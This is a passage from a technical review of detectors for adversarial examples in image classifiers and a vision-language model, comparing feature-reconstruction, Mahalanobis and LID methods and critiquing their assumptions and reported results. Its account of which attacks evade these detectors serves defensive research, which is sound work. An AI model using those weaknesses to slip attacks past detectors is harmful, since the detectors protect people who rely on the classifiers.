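Liu and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with noise on 1,000 test images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They measured the mean $L^2$ distance between the deep features of each clean image and those of its altered version.

| Perturbation | Mean distance between deep features |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, 0.3 | 36.13 |
| FGSM, 0.3 | 102.64 |
| PGD, 0.3 | 96.44 |

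Moving each pixel of a 784-pixel image by 0.3, as FGSM does, changes the image by $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$ in $L^2$ norm. If 0.3 is also the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, the noise has about the same norm before any clipping, so FGSM moved the deep features almost three times as far as noise of equal size. Both perturbations are large, since 0.3 is 30% of the range from black to white.

FGSM also caused more displacement than PGD, although PGD is usually the stronger attack, so displacement is a poor measure of how effective an attack is. Liu and colleagues do not compare these values with the distance between two ordinary digits, so a displacement of 100 could be far outside the usual range or no more than the distance from a 4 to a 9.

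*Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) measured the relative error between clean and perturbed features at each layer, and also found it higher for adversarial perturbations than for Gaussian, salt, pepper and speckle noise. The layer with the highest error varied with the architecture. It was learnable layer 2 in one network, layer 0 in another and layer 1 in a third.

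A smaller change to the input does not always lead to a smaller change in deep features. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) tested this by passing adversarial images through a denoising autoencoder before classification. The autoencoder reduced the perturbation in the image, but what remained grew to a similar level through the network's layers.

### Gradual drift or sudden jumps

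*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that the feature perturbation "gradually increases" with depth, and shows ResNet-50 feature maps that are active in irrelevant parts of the image. Chen (2018) also found that the difference between clean and adversarial feature maps widens in deeper layers, and used this to build a detector.

Asadi, Sarfi and colleagues (2019), in *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation*, tracked the direction in which features moved instead of how far. At several layers of a VGG16 network, they found the nearest neighbour of an MNIST image's features among 200 benign examples per class. For clean images, the neighbour had the correct class at least 95% of the time at every layer tested. For FGSM images, the rate fell from 69% at layer 4 to 45% at layer 7, 26% at layer 10 and 23% at layer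 13. For PGD images, it fell earlier, to 18% at layer 7 and 5% at layer 13. The network itself classified 20% of the FGSM images and 4% of the PGD images correctly, so most of the drop in accuracy appeared several layers before the output.

To find out whether the displacement grows suddenly at some layer, researchers have to compare the ratio of displacements between successive layers with the same ratio for benign changes. A curve of displacement against depth is not enough, because steady growth can also look sudden. If every layer multiplies the displacement by 1.5, it grows by a factor of 58 over ten layers, and the last layer alone contributes a third of the final value. The curve then appears to jump at the end, although every layer behaves the same way.

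### The A Few Large Shifts assumption

Yun and colleagues do this with the hypothesis that gives their paper its title, and the version that Yun and colleagues published in 2026 tests it directly. They let $z_{L+1}$ be the vector of class scores. If $D_k$ is the number of values in $z_k$, the displacement per value and its amplification from one layer to the next are

$$d_k = \frac{\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\|^2}{D_k}, \qquad A_k = \frac{d_{k+1}}{d_k + \varepsilon_A}, \qquad k = 0, \dots, L.$$

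The small constant $\varepsilon_A$ prevents division by zero. Yun and colleagues set a benign bound $b_k$ for each transition by applying random crops, horizontal flips and random noise to clean images, pooling the resulting values of $A_k$, and taking the mean plus three standard deviations.

Let $T_s$ contain the $s$ transitions with the largest $A_k$, where $s$ is much smaller than the number of layers. The assumption is that an adversarial example satisfies both

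$$\max_{k \in T_s} \frac{A_k}{b_k} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad C_s = \frac{\sum_{k \in T_s} A_k}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} A_k + \varepsilon_C} \ge \rho_s.$$

The first condition requires at least one of the largest amplifications to exceed its benign bound. The second requires these few transitions to account for a substantial share $\rho_s$ of the total. The constant $\varepsilon_C$ again only prevents division by zero.

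Yun and colleagues tested four networks on each of three datasets, using FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack with changes limited to 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale. On average, at least one transition exceeded its bound for 87.51% of attacked inputs and 3.57% of benign transformations. For attacked inputs, the largest amplification made up 70% of the total amplification. The table gives the results for each combination and the transition where the largest amplification occurred most often.

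| Dataset | Network | Attacked inputs above a bound | Share of the largest $A_k$ | Most common place of the largest $A_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97.50% | 89.91% | last features to class scores |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 89.78% | 75.84% | last features to class scores |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 95.82% | 67.01% | last features to class scores |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 96.79% | 62.71% | last features to class scores |
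| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 83.46% | 59.80% | stage 3 to stage 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 84.14% | 50.83% | stage 3 to stage 4 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 82.26% | 79.61% | stage 4 to stage 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 83.94% | 77.57% | stage 4 to stage 5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 84.56% | 75.69% | stage 3 to stage 4 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 86.22% | 71.36% | stage 3 to stage 4 |
| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 84.09% | 53.23% | input to stage 1 |
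| ImageNet | VGG-13 | 81.58% | 78.44% | input to stage 1 |

Almost every PGD input (99.94%) and 93.91% of FGSM inputs exceeded a bound, compared with 79.75% for AutoAttack and 76.43% for Carlini-Wagner. About one in four Carlini-Wagner inputs therefore showed no amplification above the benign range at any transition. The averages cover all generated attack inputs, apparently including any that failed to change the prediction.

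The low benign rate is weak evidence, because the bounds come from the same three kinds of transformation. Few benign values will usually exceed a threshold set three standard deviations above the mean. The high rate for attacks is the informative result.

The two conditions also need to hold for the same input. Yun and colleagues report separately how often any transition exceeds its bound and how concentrated the amplification is. An input can exceed a bound at a transition with a modest $A_k$ while its largest $A_k$ stays within the benign range. Such an input would count as a success in the first average, although it violates the assumption for $s = 1$.

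### How scale affects the location of the jump

On CIFAR-10, the largest amplification usually occurs between the last features and the class scores. A jump there is less informative about the hidden layers than a jump anywhere else, because an attack has to change the scores to succeed. A detector that reconstructs only hidden features does not measure that step.

Part of this pattern may come from the division by $D_k$. In the standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the last feature vector has 512 values. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, so the amplification at the last step is

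$$\frac{\|\ell(x') - \ell(x)\|^2 / 10}{\|z_L(x') - z_L(x)\|^2 / 512} = 51.2 \times \frac{\|\ell(x') - \ell(x)\|^2}{\|z_L(x') - z_L(x)\|^2},$$

apart from the small constant. With the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 the factor is 5.12, and with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet it is 0.512. For these two networks, the largest amplification falls at the last step only on the dataset where the factor is largest. This does not affect the comparison with benign inputs, because the same factor appears in $b_k$ and cancels. It does affect the concentration $C_s$, which adds amplifications from different transitions without dividing by their bounds.

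The concentration, the largest amplification's share of the sum, also doesn't measure how much a change grows overall, because successive amplifications multiply. Amplifications of 10, 0.1 and 1 leave the displacement per value where it started, yet the concentration is 90%. Three amplifications of 4 multiply the displacement by 64, but the concentration is only a third. A high concentration shows that one amplification is much larger than the rest, which could also be true of benign changes. The summary of the experiment gives the concentration only for attacks.

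### Whether the benign changes are a fair comparison

A fair test of whether attacks grow unusually fast would compare them with benign changes of the same initial size. Crops and flips probably don't meet this condition. On a colour scale from 0 to 1, an attack that moves every pixel by 8/255 has $d_0 \approx 0.001$. If a flip typically changes each pixel by 0.2, it has $d_0 \approx 0.04$, about 40 times as large. In describing their test, Yun and colleagues don't give sizes for the crops or the noise.

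The size of the initial change matters because displacement cannot grow indefinitely. Benign features occupy a limited range at each layer, and a change that already moves the features most of the way across that range has little room left to grow. If the flip starts at a displacement of 0.04 per value, the attack starts at 0.001, and both reach 0.08 at some deep layer, the flip has grown by a factor of 2 and the attack by a factor of 80, although the features moved equally far. Some of the excess amplification under attack may therefore be due only to its smaller initial size.

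In the same paper, Yun and colleagues found that the false positive rate (FPR) depends heavily on which benign changes they used to set the detection threshold. They combined the largest $A_k$ with a measure of output instability and set the threshold for an FPR of 5%. When they used only noise to set it, the combined score flagged 65.60% of crops and 54.25% of flips. When they used only crops, it flagged 22.31% of noisy images and 26.61% of flips. When they used all three, the rates were between 4% and 6%.

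The constant $\varepsilon_A$, set to $10^{-4}$, removes most of the measured amplification of very small perturbations but hardly affects large benign changes. Suppose a layer multiplies the displacement per value by 5. If $d_k$ is 0.001, the formula gives 4.5, close to the true value. If $d_k$ is 0.000001, the constant dominates the denominator and the formula gives about 0.05, a hundredth of the true value. This could help explain the lower rate for Carlini-Wagner, which often finds smaller perturbations than the limit allows.

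These two biases have opposite effects, and the published averages do not show which is stronger. The experiments with equal-sized noise support the claim that attacks grow faster than chance, but they cover far fewer networks. Together with the 12 combinations, they make unusual growth likely for FGSM and PGD at common perturbation limits. They do not show how concentrated that growth is. Yun and colleagues call their assumption a hypothesis that depends on the setting.

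### Large movement inside the normal range

Computing $d_k$ and $A_k$ requires the clean version of the input, so Yun and colleagues use them only to motivate their detector. The detector itself fits models to benign features and measures those models' errors on a single input.

A large displacement does not always raise the reconstruction error. In a good classifier, the features of a cat photograph and a lorry photograph are far apart, and both are normal. If an attack moves the cat's features into the middle of the lorry region, the displacement is just as large, but a same-layer reconstructor has nothing unusual to detect. The nearest-neighbour results of Asadi and colleagues are compatible with this. At layer 13, most of the attacked digits were closest to a benign example of a wrong class. However, the class of the nearest neighbour does not show how far away it is, so the features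 could have landed among the wrong class's benign examples or in empty space on the near side of them.

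## Detectors that reconstruct a single layer

A same-layer reconstructor flags an attack only if the altered features look abnormal on their own. Wójcik and colleagues ran the fullest direct test of this, with two network designs, three image datasets and five attacks. Their detector usually caught attacks that use the whole perturbation budget, but it often did little better than chance against DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, which search for the smallest change that fools the network.

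### The two hypotheses

Let $M$ be the manifold of normal data and $\gamma(\varepsilon)$ the adversarial example that an attack makes from a clean input when it may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. As $\varepsilon$ grows from zero, $\gamma(\varepsilon)$ traces a path that starts at the clean input. With $\gamma_M(\varepsilon)$ as the nearest point on $M$, the path splits into two parts:

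$$\gamma(\varepsilon) = \gamma_M(\varepsilon) + n(\varepsilon).$$

The first part follows the movement along the manifold. The remainder $n(\varepsilon)$ is perpendicular to the manifold, and its length measures the departure from it. In these terms, the first hypothesis of Wójcik and colleagues is that the perpendicular part dominates as $\varepsilon$ increases. Their second is that hidden layers show the divergence more clearly than pixels do, which they argue from the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A large product doesn't guarantee that the divergence grows, so the support for this hypothesis comes from the experiments.

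Almost any unstructured change to an image is mostly perpendicular to the manifold, so a dominant perpendicular part doesn't distinguish an attack from harmless noise. Suppose images lie near a 20-dimensional manifold in a space of 3,072 pixel values. A change in a random direction has on average 20/3,072, or about 0.65%, of its squared length along the manifold. A detector therefore needs a departure from the manifold that is large compared with those of benign inputs, including noisy ones.

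### How the detector works

Wójcik and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 and a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In a DenseNet, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block. They fitted an autoencoder to the features of benign images at the end of each group of blocks and left the classifier unchanged. Each encoder has three convolutional layers and a final layer that outputs a code of 64 numbers, and the decoder mirrors it.

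These are Wasserstein autoencoders. Their training loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty for any difference between the distribution of the codes and a chosen distribution, typically a Gaussian. Because of this penalty, the norm of a code can help show whether an input is unusual. If the target is a standard Gaussian, the norm of a 64-number code is usually close to 8, and benign inputs hardly ever produce a norm of 12.

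Each autoencoder supplies a reconstruction error and a latent norm, which a final classifier uses to label the input benign or adversarial. In the unsupervised setting, the classifier is an Isolation Forest fitted only to benign training images. It splits the data at random thresholds and treats inputs as abnormal if a few splits are enough to isolate them. In the supervised setting, a support vector machine (SVM) learns to separate benign from adversarial inputs using labelled examples of the attack it is meant to detect. For their main results, Wójcik and colleagues gave the SVM the full 64-number latent codes instead of the reconstruction errors and norms. They trained it on 10% of the test set and evaluated it on the rest.

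The benign half of the test set contains clean images and noisy copies that the classifier labels correctly, and the adversarial half contains altered images that it labels wrongly. Excluding failed attacks makes sense for this question, but excluding misclassified benign images is more doubtful. These probably include some of the most unusual inputs, so the scores may be somewhat inflated.

### Scores with and without labelled attacks

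The table gives the AUROC in percent for each combination. The number before the slash is for the detector trained only on benign data, and the number after it is for the detector trained on labelled attacks.

| Network and dataset | FGSM | BIM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.38 / 100.00 | 97.51 / 99.99 | 94.20 / 99.61 | 65.31 / 91.36 | 68.15 / 97.75 |
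| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 97.95 / 100.00 | 95.68 / 99.88 | 87.19 / 96.63 | 61.86 / 88.17 | 62.28 / 96.40 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 96.50 / 99.98 | 94.07 / 99.75 | 93.70 / 99.43 | 83.80 / 97.26 | 84.81 / 97.80 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.24 / 99.98 | 94.93 / 99.61 | 77.25 / 97.39 | 78.19 / 86.41 | 74.29 / 95.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 95.59 / 100.00 | 80.23 / 99.52 | 70.98 / 98.12 | 71.06 / 77.98 | 73.02 / 96.41 |
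| ResNet, SVHN | 98.90 / 99.81 | 95.49 / 99.10 | 83.62 / 97.41 | 89.36 / 95.45 | 90.02 / 97.31 |

The unsupervised scores are the relevant ones for claim 3, that the movement takes features off the normal set. A detector with an AUROC of 65.31% would be close to useless in operation. If benign and adversarial scores both followed normal distributions with equal variance, it would catch about 14% of attacks at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, while a detector with an AUROC of 97.51% would catch about 87%.

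The margin argument predicts the weak results on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, because neither attack has to move the features much further than is needed to change the prediction. BIM and PGD, by contrast, keep raising the loss after the label has changed. In a separate experiment with ResNet on CIFAR-10, Wójcik and colleagues varied the number of PGD iterations and found that longer attacks were easier to detect. They leave the explanation open, but features that keep moving past the decision boundary would produce this result.

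However, budget is only part of the explanation. BIM and PGD are nearly the same procedure, yet on ResNet with CIFAR-10 the unsupervised detector scored 94.93% on BIM and 77.25% on PGD. Wójcik and colleagues group PGD with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner as attacks that keep an example inside the normal manifold for several layers, which is why the deepest layers best separate these attacks from normal examples.

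### What the labels add

Training on labelled attacks raises the DeepFool score for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 by 26 points and the Carlini-Wagner score by almost 30. In the main comparison, the supervised detector also receives the full codes, so an additional comparison separates the effect of the labels from that of the codes.

| Training data of the final classifier | Numbers from each layer | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
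|---|---|---|---|
| Benign only | error | 65.28 | 70.35 |
| Benign only | error and latent norm | 65.31 | 68.15 |
| Labelled attacks | error | 78.81 | 84.95 |
| Labelled attacks | error and latent norm | 88.26 | 94.34 |
| Labelled attacks | full latent code | 91.36 | 97.75 |

Most of the gain comes from the labels. Labelled training on the same two numbers per layer accounts for 23 of the 26 points gained on DeepFool and 26 of the 30 on Carlini-Wagner. Using the full code adds only about 3 points in each case, and on ResNet it lowers the DeepFool score on all three datasets.

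Labels can help even if adversarial inputs depart no further from normal ones. A supervised classifier can learn which layers matter and which combinations of errors are suspicious, such as a normal error early in the network with a slightly raised one at the end. It can also learn that noisy images are benign, whereas the Isolation Forest has no noisy examples in its training data and may rank them as abnormal.

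A supervised detector can even exploit features that look too normal. On ResNet with CIFAR-10, an Isolation Forest that used only the latent norm scored 46.24% on DeepFool, slightly worse than guessing, so the attacked images tended to look a little more ordinary than the benign ones. A detector trained with labels on the same norms scored 64.41%. A high supervised score therefore shows that attacked features differ consistently from benign ones, but not necessarily that they lie farther from the manifold.

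Training the detector on examples of one attack can improve or worsen its detection of others. After training on FGSM alone, the detector for DenseNet on CIFAR-10 reached 84.59% on DeepFool and 92.44% on Carlini-Wagner, far above its scores when trained only on benign inputs. But for ResNet on SVHN, the FGSM-trained detector reached only 75.66% on DeepFool, compared with 89.36% when trained only on benign inputs.

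### Whether the error shows perpendicular movement

Wójcik and colleagues support their first hypothesis in two ways. They increased the perturbation of a single image step by step, up to twice the usual limit, and plotted its reconstruction error against its latent norm. The error moved further from the normal range than the latent norm did, which they say partially confirms the hypothesis. They also compared detectors that used only the error with detectors that used only the norm. Without labels, the error gave the higher AUROC in 27 of 30 combinations of network, dataset and attack. With labels, it did so in 22 of 30.

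These results are good evidence that the error works as a detection score. In the unsupervised setting, it did about as well alone as with the norm, and adding the norm lowered the AUROC slightly more often than it raised it. The results are much weaker evidence about the direction of movement, because the error is a fairly good measure of movement perpendicular to the manifold, while the latent norm is a very poor measure of movement along it. For example, two independent codes from a 64-dimensional standard Gaussian both have norms near 8, but they typically lie about 11 apart.

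The full-code results are evidence against the hypothesis. A latent code describes a position on the decoder's surface and contains no residual, yet a detector using only the code reached an AUROC of 97.75% on Carlini-Wagner. On DenseNet with CIFAR-100, replacing the error and norm with the full code raised the Carlini-Wagner score from 88.25% to 96.40%. So attacks clearly change the coordinates along the surface. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because an encoder can also respond to a perpendicular change by outputting a different code.

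The one clear exception to the error's advantage is PGD on ResNet with CIFAR-100, where the unsupervised detector reached 76.67% with the norm and only 58.00% with the error. At least in that case, the attacked features were unusual mostly in their code.

*Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) combines the same two kinds of evidence, reconstruction error and the shift in the latent code, for networks that several devices run jointly. It obtains both by fitting a variational autoencoder, which also steers its codes towards a chosen distribution, to intermediate features. The attack it studies also uses a variational autoencoder and interpolates between latent codes. According to the paper, benign and adversarial features should overlap strongly before encoding and separate in both measures afterwards. Because the attack shifts latent codes, it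 favours a detector that measures those shifts, so the design gives little evidence about small pixel perturbations.

### Sparse autoencoders in a vision-language model

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies the idea to a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. Its detector, SAEgis, trains an autoencoder to reconstruct features but uses the code (the encoder's output) to detect attacks, rather than the reconstruction error.

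A sparse autoencoder has a much longer code than a bottleneck autoencoder, but only a few entries can be active at once. Here, 64 of the 32,768 entries can be active at a time. The experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, with autoencoders trained on 500,000 samples at nine places across the vision encoder, the projection layers that pass visual information to the language model, and the language model.

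SAEgis next looks for code entries that respond to attacks. The model represents an image as a set $T$ of tokens, each with its own feature vector. If $a_{i,t}(x)$ is the activation of entry $i$ at token $t$, the entry's score for image $x$ is

$$\text{score}_i(x) = \max_{t \in T} a_{i,t}(x) \cdot \log\bigl(1 + |\{t \in T : a_{i,t}(x) > 0\}|\bigr).$$

The score is high if the entry is strongly active somewhere and active in many places. SAEgis subtracts each entry's average score on clean images from its average on adversarial ones and keeps the 256 entries with the largest differences. For a new image, it computes the average number of these entries that are active per token. It flags the image if this average exceeds the 98th percentile for a separate set of clean images, for a target FPR of 2%. SAEgis needs labelled attacks to choose the entries but only clean data to set the threshold.

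The paper also tried the autoencoder's reconstruction error as an anomaly score and found "negligible differences between clean and adversarial inputs". It gives no figures, but the finding bears on claims 3 and 4. The altered features may have stayed inside the normal set. Two of the three attacks in the experiments, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, optimise an image against a chosen target image, so its features could end up looking like those of another ordinary picture. Alternatively, the features may have left the normal set and the autoencoder reconstructed them anyway, since the many possible combinations of 64 entries might let it reproduce vectors far from any benign example. The result doesn't show which explanation is correct, but either would make a detector that relies on the residual fail.

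*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) found a similar overlap with a decoder that reconstructs the image from hidden features. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the reconstruction losses of clean and adversarial inputs overlapped so much that the paper abandoned using them as a detection threshold.

The selected code entries did much better. The next table compares SAEgis with a baseline that has no autoencoder. The baseline checks whether an image's raw features point more towards the average clean image or the average adversarial one. Precision is the share of flagged images that are adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags. The test sets contain equal numbers of clean and adversarial images.

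| Detector | Same kind of images: precision / recall | Different kind of images: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Raw features, one layer | 98.3 / 88.4 | 67.8 / 92.5 |
| Raw features, three layers | 97.6 / 98.6 | 71.4 / 99.9 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1 / 89.9 | 93.3 / 85.3 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7 / 97.0 | 93.1 / 96.2 |

When the test images resemble those used for selection, raw features work as well as the autoencoder, so the attack signal exists in the layer before any reconstruction. The sparse code has an advantage when the detector moves from natural photographs to medical images or the reverse. In one such test, the raw-feature baseline flagged every image, including the clean ones.

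SAEgis also raises more false alarms than intended when the test images differ from those used to select its entries. With entries selected on medical images and three layers combined, its precision on one set of photographs was 84.0% for M-Attack and 81.9% for FOA-Attack, at a recall of 100%. With 100 clean and 100 adversarial test images, this means it flagged 19 and 22 of the clean ones, roughly ten times the intended rate.

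The best placement depends on what changes between selecting the entries and using the detector. In a preliminary test that moved from photographs to medical images under FOA-Attack, the best three of nine placements were the first block of the vision encoder, block 10 of the same encoder and the second projection layer. The single-layer version uses the projection layer, which works poorly when the attack changes. When entries were selected on the older SSA-CWA attack and tested on M-Attack, recall on the two sets of photographs was 35% and 58% at the projection layer, compared with 91% and 98% at the first vision block. On medical images, recall was 83% at the first block, 56% at block 10 and 30% at the projection layer.

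The paper suggests that different attacks leave similar fine textures, which early layers capture, but shift the overall content of an image in different ways. The overlap between selected entries is consistent with this, since SSA-CWA shares many entries with the two newer attacks at the first block and progressively fewer in deeper layers. Adding the projection layer to the first block still raised recall on medical images from 83% to 90%, and adding block 10 as well left it at 90%.

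### Rival scores on unfamiliar attacks

Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) also compare an input's features with benign ones, so their results show whether the weaknesses above are specific to reconstruction. In the supervised comparison by Wójcik and colleagues, the detector using autoencoder codes beat a Mahalanobis detector in 26 of 30 combinations, and three of its four losses were on DeepFool. When both detectors were trained only on FGSM and tested on BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, the Mahalanobis detector did better in 10 of 18 combinations.

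LID can depend even more heavily on the attacks in its training data. In Yun and colleagues' tests on ImageNet with a DenseNet-121, its AUROC on PGD was 98.09% when the training data included PGD examples and 52.56% when it didn't. The drop on FGSM was smaller, from 99.24% to 90.32%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110, LID reached only 73.61% on FGSM and 67.98% on PGD, even when it was trained on those attacks.

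*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares a Mahalanobis detector with a test based on adding noise to radiological images. The Mahalanobis detector detected typical attacks well, but it was less accurate than the noise test on all three networks and raised more false alarms. For one network, a vision transformer, the comparison used only one layer to limit computation, which may have put the Mahalanobis detector at a disadvantage.

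An attack can also be unfamiliar because the attacker built it on a different network. *Towards Black-box Adversarial Example Detection* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) trained detectors on attacks against a ResNet-18 and tested them on adversarial examples made with other networks. The table shows the average AUROC on CIFAR-10.

| Network used to make the attack | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
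| The classifier itself | 76.75 | 87.67 |
| One other network, ordinary training | 71.19 | 80.32 |
| One other network, adversarial training | 57.32 | 60.40 |
| Two other networks together, adversarial training | 50.89 | 48.39 |

Both detectors were at chance level against attacks from two adversarially trained networks, meaning networks trained on adversarial examples to make them more robust. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the detectors' reliance on the classifier under attack for both their features and their training examples. Their own detector reconstructs the image with a variational autoencoder and measures how much the classifier's features change as a result. It scored higher in most settings, but its pixel-based version scored only 51.75% in the hardest one. That score rose to 66.51% when the features came from a different network.

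## Detectors that predict one layer from another

A same-layer detector misses an attack that moves a cat photograph's features in among those of lorry photographs. A cross-layer detector can still flag the image if its features from earlier layers still resemble a cat's. Three detectors use this cross-layer approach, all with reconstructors trained only on benign inputs.

| Detector | What the reconstructor receives | What it estimates |
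|---|---|---|
| Recovery Testing (Yun and colleagues) | the last feature vector | the features of each earlier layer |
| Layer Regression (Mumcu and Yilmaz) | parts of three earlier layers | the feature vector just before the output |
| DAFAR (Liu and colleagues) | deep features | the input image |

### How the relation between layers can break

The network computes each layer from the one before, even for an adversarial input. If an altered input had exactly the same features at layer $k$ as some benign input, all its later features would match too, and the relation between the layers would be normal. The relation can be abnormal only if the features at layer $k$ differ at least slightly from those of every benign input. The second half of claim 3 can therefore only mean that this difference is too small for a same-layer detector to flag, and that later layers amplify it.

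Suppose an early layer outputs two numbers, $(u, w)$. The first is $-1$ for cats and 1 for lorries, and the second varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The last feature is $z = u + 20w$, so it lies near $-1$ for cats and near 1 for lorries. An attack raises $w$ from 0 to 0.1 for one cat. This moves the early features only from $(-1, 0)$ to $(-1, 0.1)$, but it moves the last feature from $-1$ to 1, a typical value for a lorry.

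A same-layer reconstructor that keeps only $u$ has an error of 0.01 at the early layer. That error would stand out in this example, but in a layer with hundreds of features the benign error can easily fluctuate by more than 0.01. At the last layer, the attacked value is normal.

A backward reconstructor predicts $(u, w)$ from $z$, returning $(-1, 0)$ if $z$ is negative and $(1, 0)$ if it is positive. Its average benign error is 0.0001, and its error on the attacked cat is 4.01. A forward reconstructor that predicts $z$ from $u$ alone has an average benign error of 0.04 and an error of 4 on the attacked cat, so it also detects the attack. But a forward reconstructor that learns the full formula $u + 20w$ has zero error on every input, attacked or not. Forward prediction therefore detects attacks only if the reconstructor does not reproduce the network's response to unusual changes.

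The same reasoning gives a general condition. Suppose the estimate for a clean input lies within $\epsilon$ of its target. An attack moves the target by $\Delta t$ and the estimate by $\Delta p$, so the new difference between them is the old one plus $\Delta t - \Delta p$. The error must rise if

$$\|\Delta t - \Delta p\| > 2\epsilon.$$

In the example, backward reconstruction meets this condition because the estimate moves by 2 and the target by only 0.1. Forward reconstruction meets it because the target moves by 2 and the estimate does not move. An attack can avoid a large error if the target and the estimate move together, or if both hardly move.

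### Recovery Testing

Yun and colleagues choose a starting layer $k_0$ and train a small network $R_k$ for each layer from $k_0$ to $L-1$. It receives the last feature vector $z_L$ and estimates $z_k$. Training uses benign images without labels and minimises the squared error. For a new input, the error at layer $k$ is

$$e_k(x) = \|z_k(x) - R_k(z_L(x))\|^2.$$

The last features omit much of what the early layers contain, so $R_k$ usually cannot restore $z_k$ exactly. With unlimited data, the best estimate by squared error is the average $z_k$ among benign inputs with the same $z_L$. For a cat photograph, this is roughly the early features of a typical cat. If an attack gives the photograph the last features of a lorry, the estimate becomes the early features of a typical lorry. The error then rises only if the photograph's early features are farther from a typical lorry's than from a typical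 cat's, which may not be true in layers that respond mostly to colour and texture.

To combine the errors from $n = L - k_0$ layers, Yun and colleagues use the score

$$S_{RT} = \bigl(\log n - H(\mathrm{softmax}(e))\bigr) \times \log\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_k e_k\Bigr).$$

Softmax turns the errors into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger errors receiving larger shares. The entropy $H$ of these shares is highest, at $\log n$, when they are all equal. The first factor therefore measures how concentrated the error is in a few layers, and the second measures its average size. With four layers and natural logarithms, the score behaves as follows.

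| Errors at the four layers | Concentration | Log of the mean error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 1, 5) | 1.12 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.02 | −1.61 | −0.03 |
| (10, 10, 10, 50) | 1.39 | 3.00 | 4.15 |
| (0, 0, 0, 3.6) | 1.03 | −0.11 | −0.11 |

The score depends on the scale of the features, which is arbitrary. An input with errors (1, 1, 1, 5) scores higher than one with errors (5, 5, 5, 5), which scores 0. Rescaling the features so that every error shrinks to a tenth of its size reverses the order, because the first input then scores −0.03 and the second still scores 0.

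The formula also gives a score of 0 to an attack that raises the errors equally at every layer, however large the errors are. When the mean error is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so greater concentration lowers the score. For this reason, the last input in the table scores below an input with an error of 0.1 at every layer, even though it has a large error at one layer.

Yun and colleagues found that the size of the errors mattered more than their concentration. They removed each factor in turn and measured the average AUROC over five attacks on a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10. Removing the logarithm of the mean error lowered the average by 10.02 points, and removing the concentration lowered it by 1.04.

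### The assumptions behind the theorem

Yun and colleagues also prove a condition under which the error must rise. They assume that $R_k$ restores benign features to within a small distance $\epsilon$. For an altered input $x'$, the error at layer $k$ is then larger than for the clean input $x$ if

$$\|z_k(x') - z_k(x)\| > 2\epsilon + \|R_k(z_L(x')) - R_k(z_L(x))\|.$$

To keep the last term small, they assume that $R_k$ is Lipschitz with a constant $\alpha$ much smaller than 1, so its output changes far less than the last features do. The theorem covers a special case of the condition above, where the target changes a lot and the estimate hardly changes.

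The two assumptions conflict unless the early features vary much less than the last ones. If $x$ and $y$ are two benign inputs, an accurate $R_k$ must give them estimates about as far apart as their real features at layer $k$. This requires

$$\alpha \ge \frac{\|z_k(x) - z_k(y)\| - 2\epsilon}{\|z_L(x) - z_L(y)\|}.$$

If a cat and a lorry are 20 apart at layer $k$ and 10 apart at the last layer, and $\epsilon$ is 1, then $\alpha$ must be at least 1.8. Multiplying $z_L$ by 1,000 and adjusting $R_k$ to match would reduce $\alpha$ without changing the estimates or their errors.

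A recovery network can still be nearly flat around each benign input if it changes steeply in the gaps between groups of inputs. The backward reconstructor in the cat example does this by giving one fixed output for all cats and another for all lorries. It is also accurate only if benign inputs with similar last features have similar early features.

The theorem's condition can still fail when the estimate is locally flat, because a successful attack often moves $z_L$ from one group to another. In the cat example, the early features move by 0.1 and the estimate by 2, so the condition fails even though the error rises from 0 to 4.01. The theorem covers attacks that disturb a middle layer strongly but move the last features too little to change the estimate much. It gives no guarantee when the early features barely move and the estimate changes a lot, which is the case that makes backward reconstruction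 most plausible.

The experiments suggest that $R_k$ doesn't need to be very accurate. When Yun and colleagues reduced the width of the recovery networks from 512 to 64, the average AUROC rose by 1.47 points. It rose by 8.34 points on the Square attack and changed by half a point or less on each of the others.

### The companion test at the output

Recovery Testing uses the last features, $z_L$, without checking them, because there is no later hidden layer from which to estimate them. It therefore cannot check the step from $z_L$ to the class scores (logits). It can also miss an attack that moves $z_L$ just across a class boundary, because the estimates of the earlier layers may barely change.

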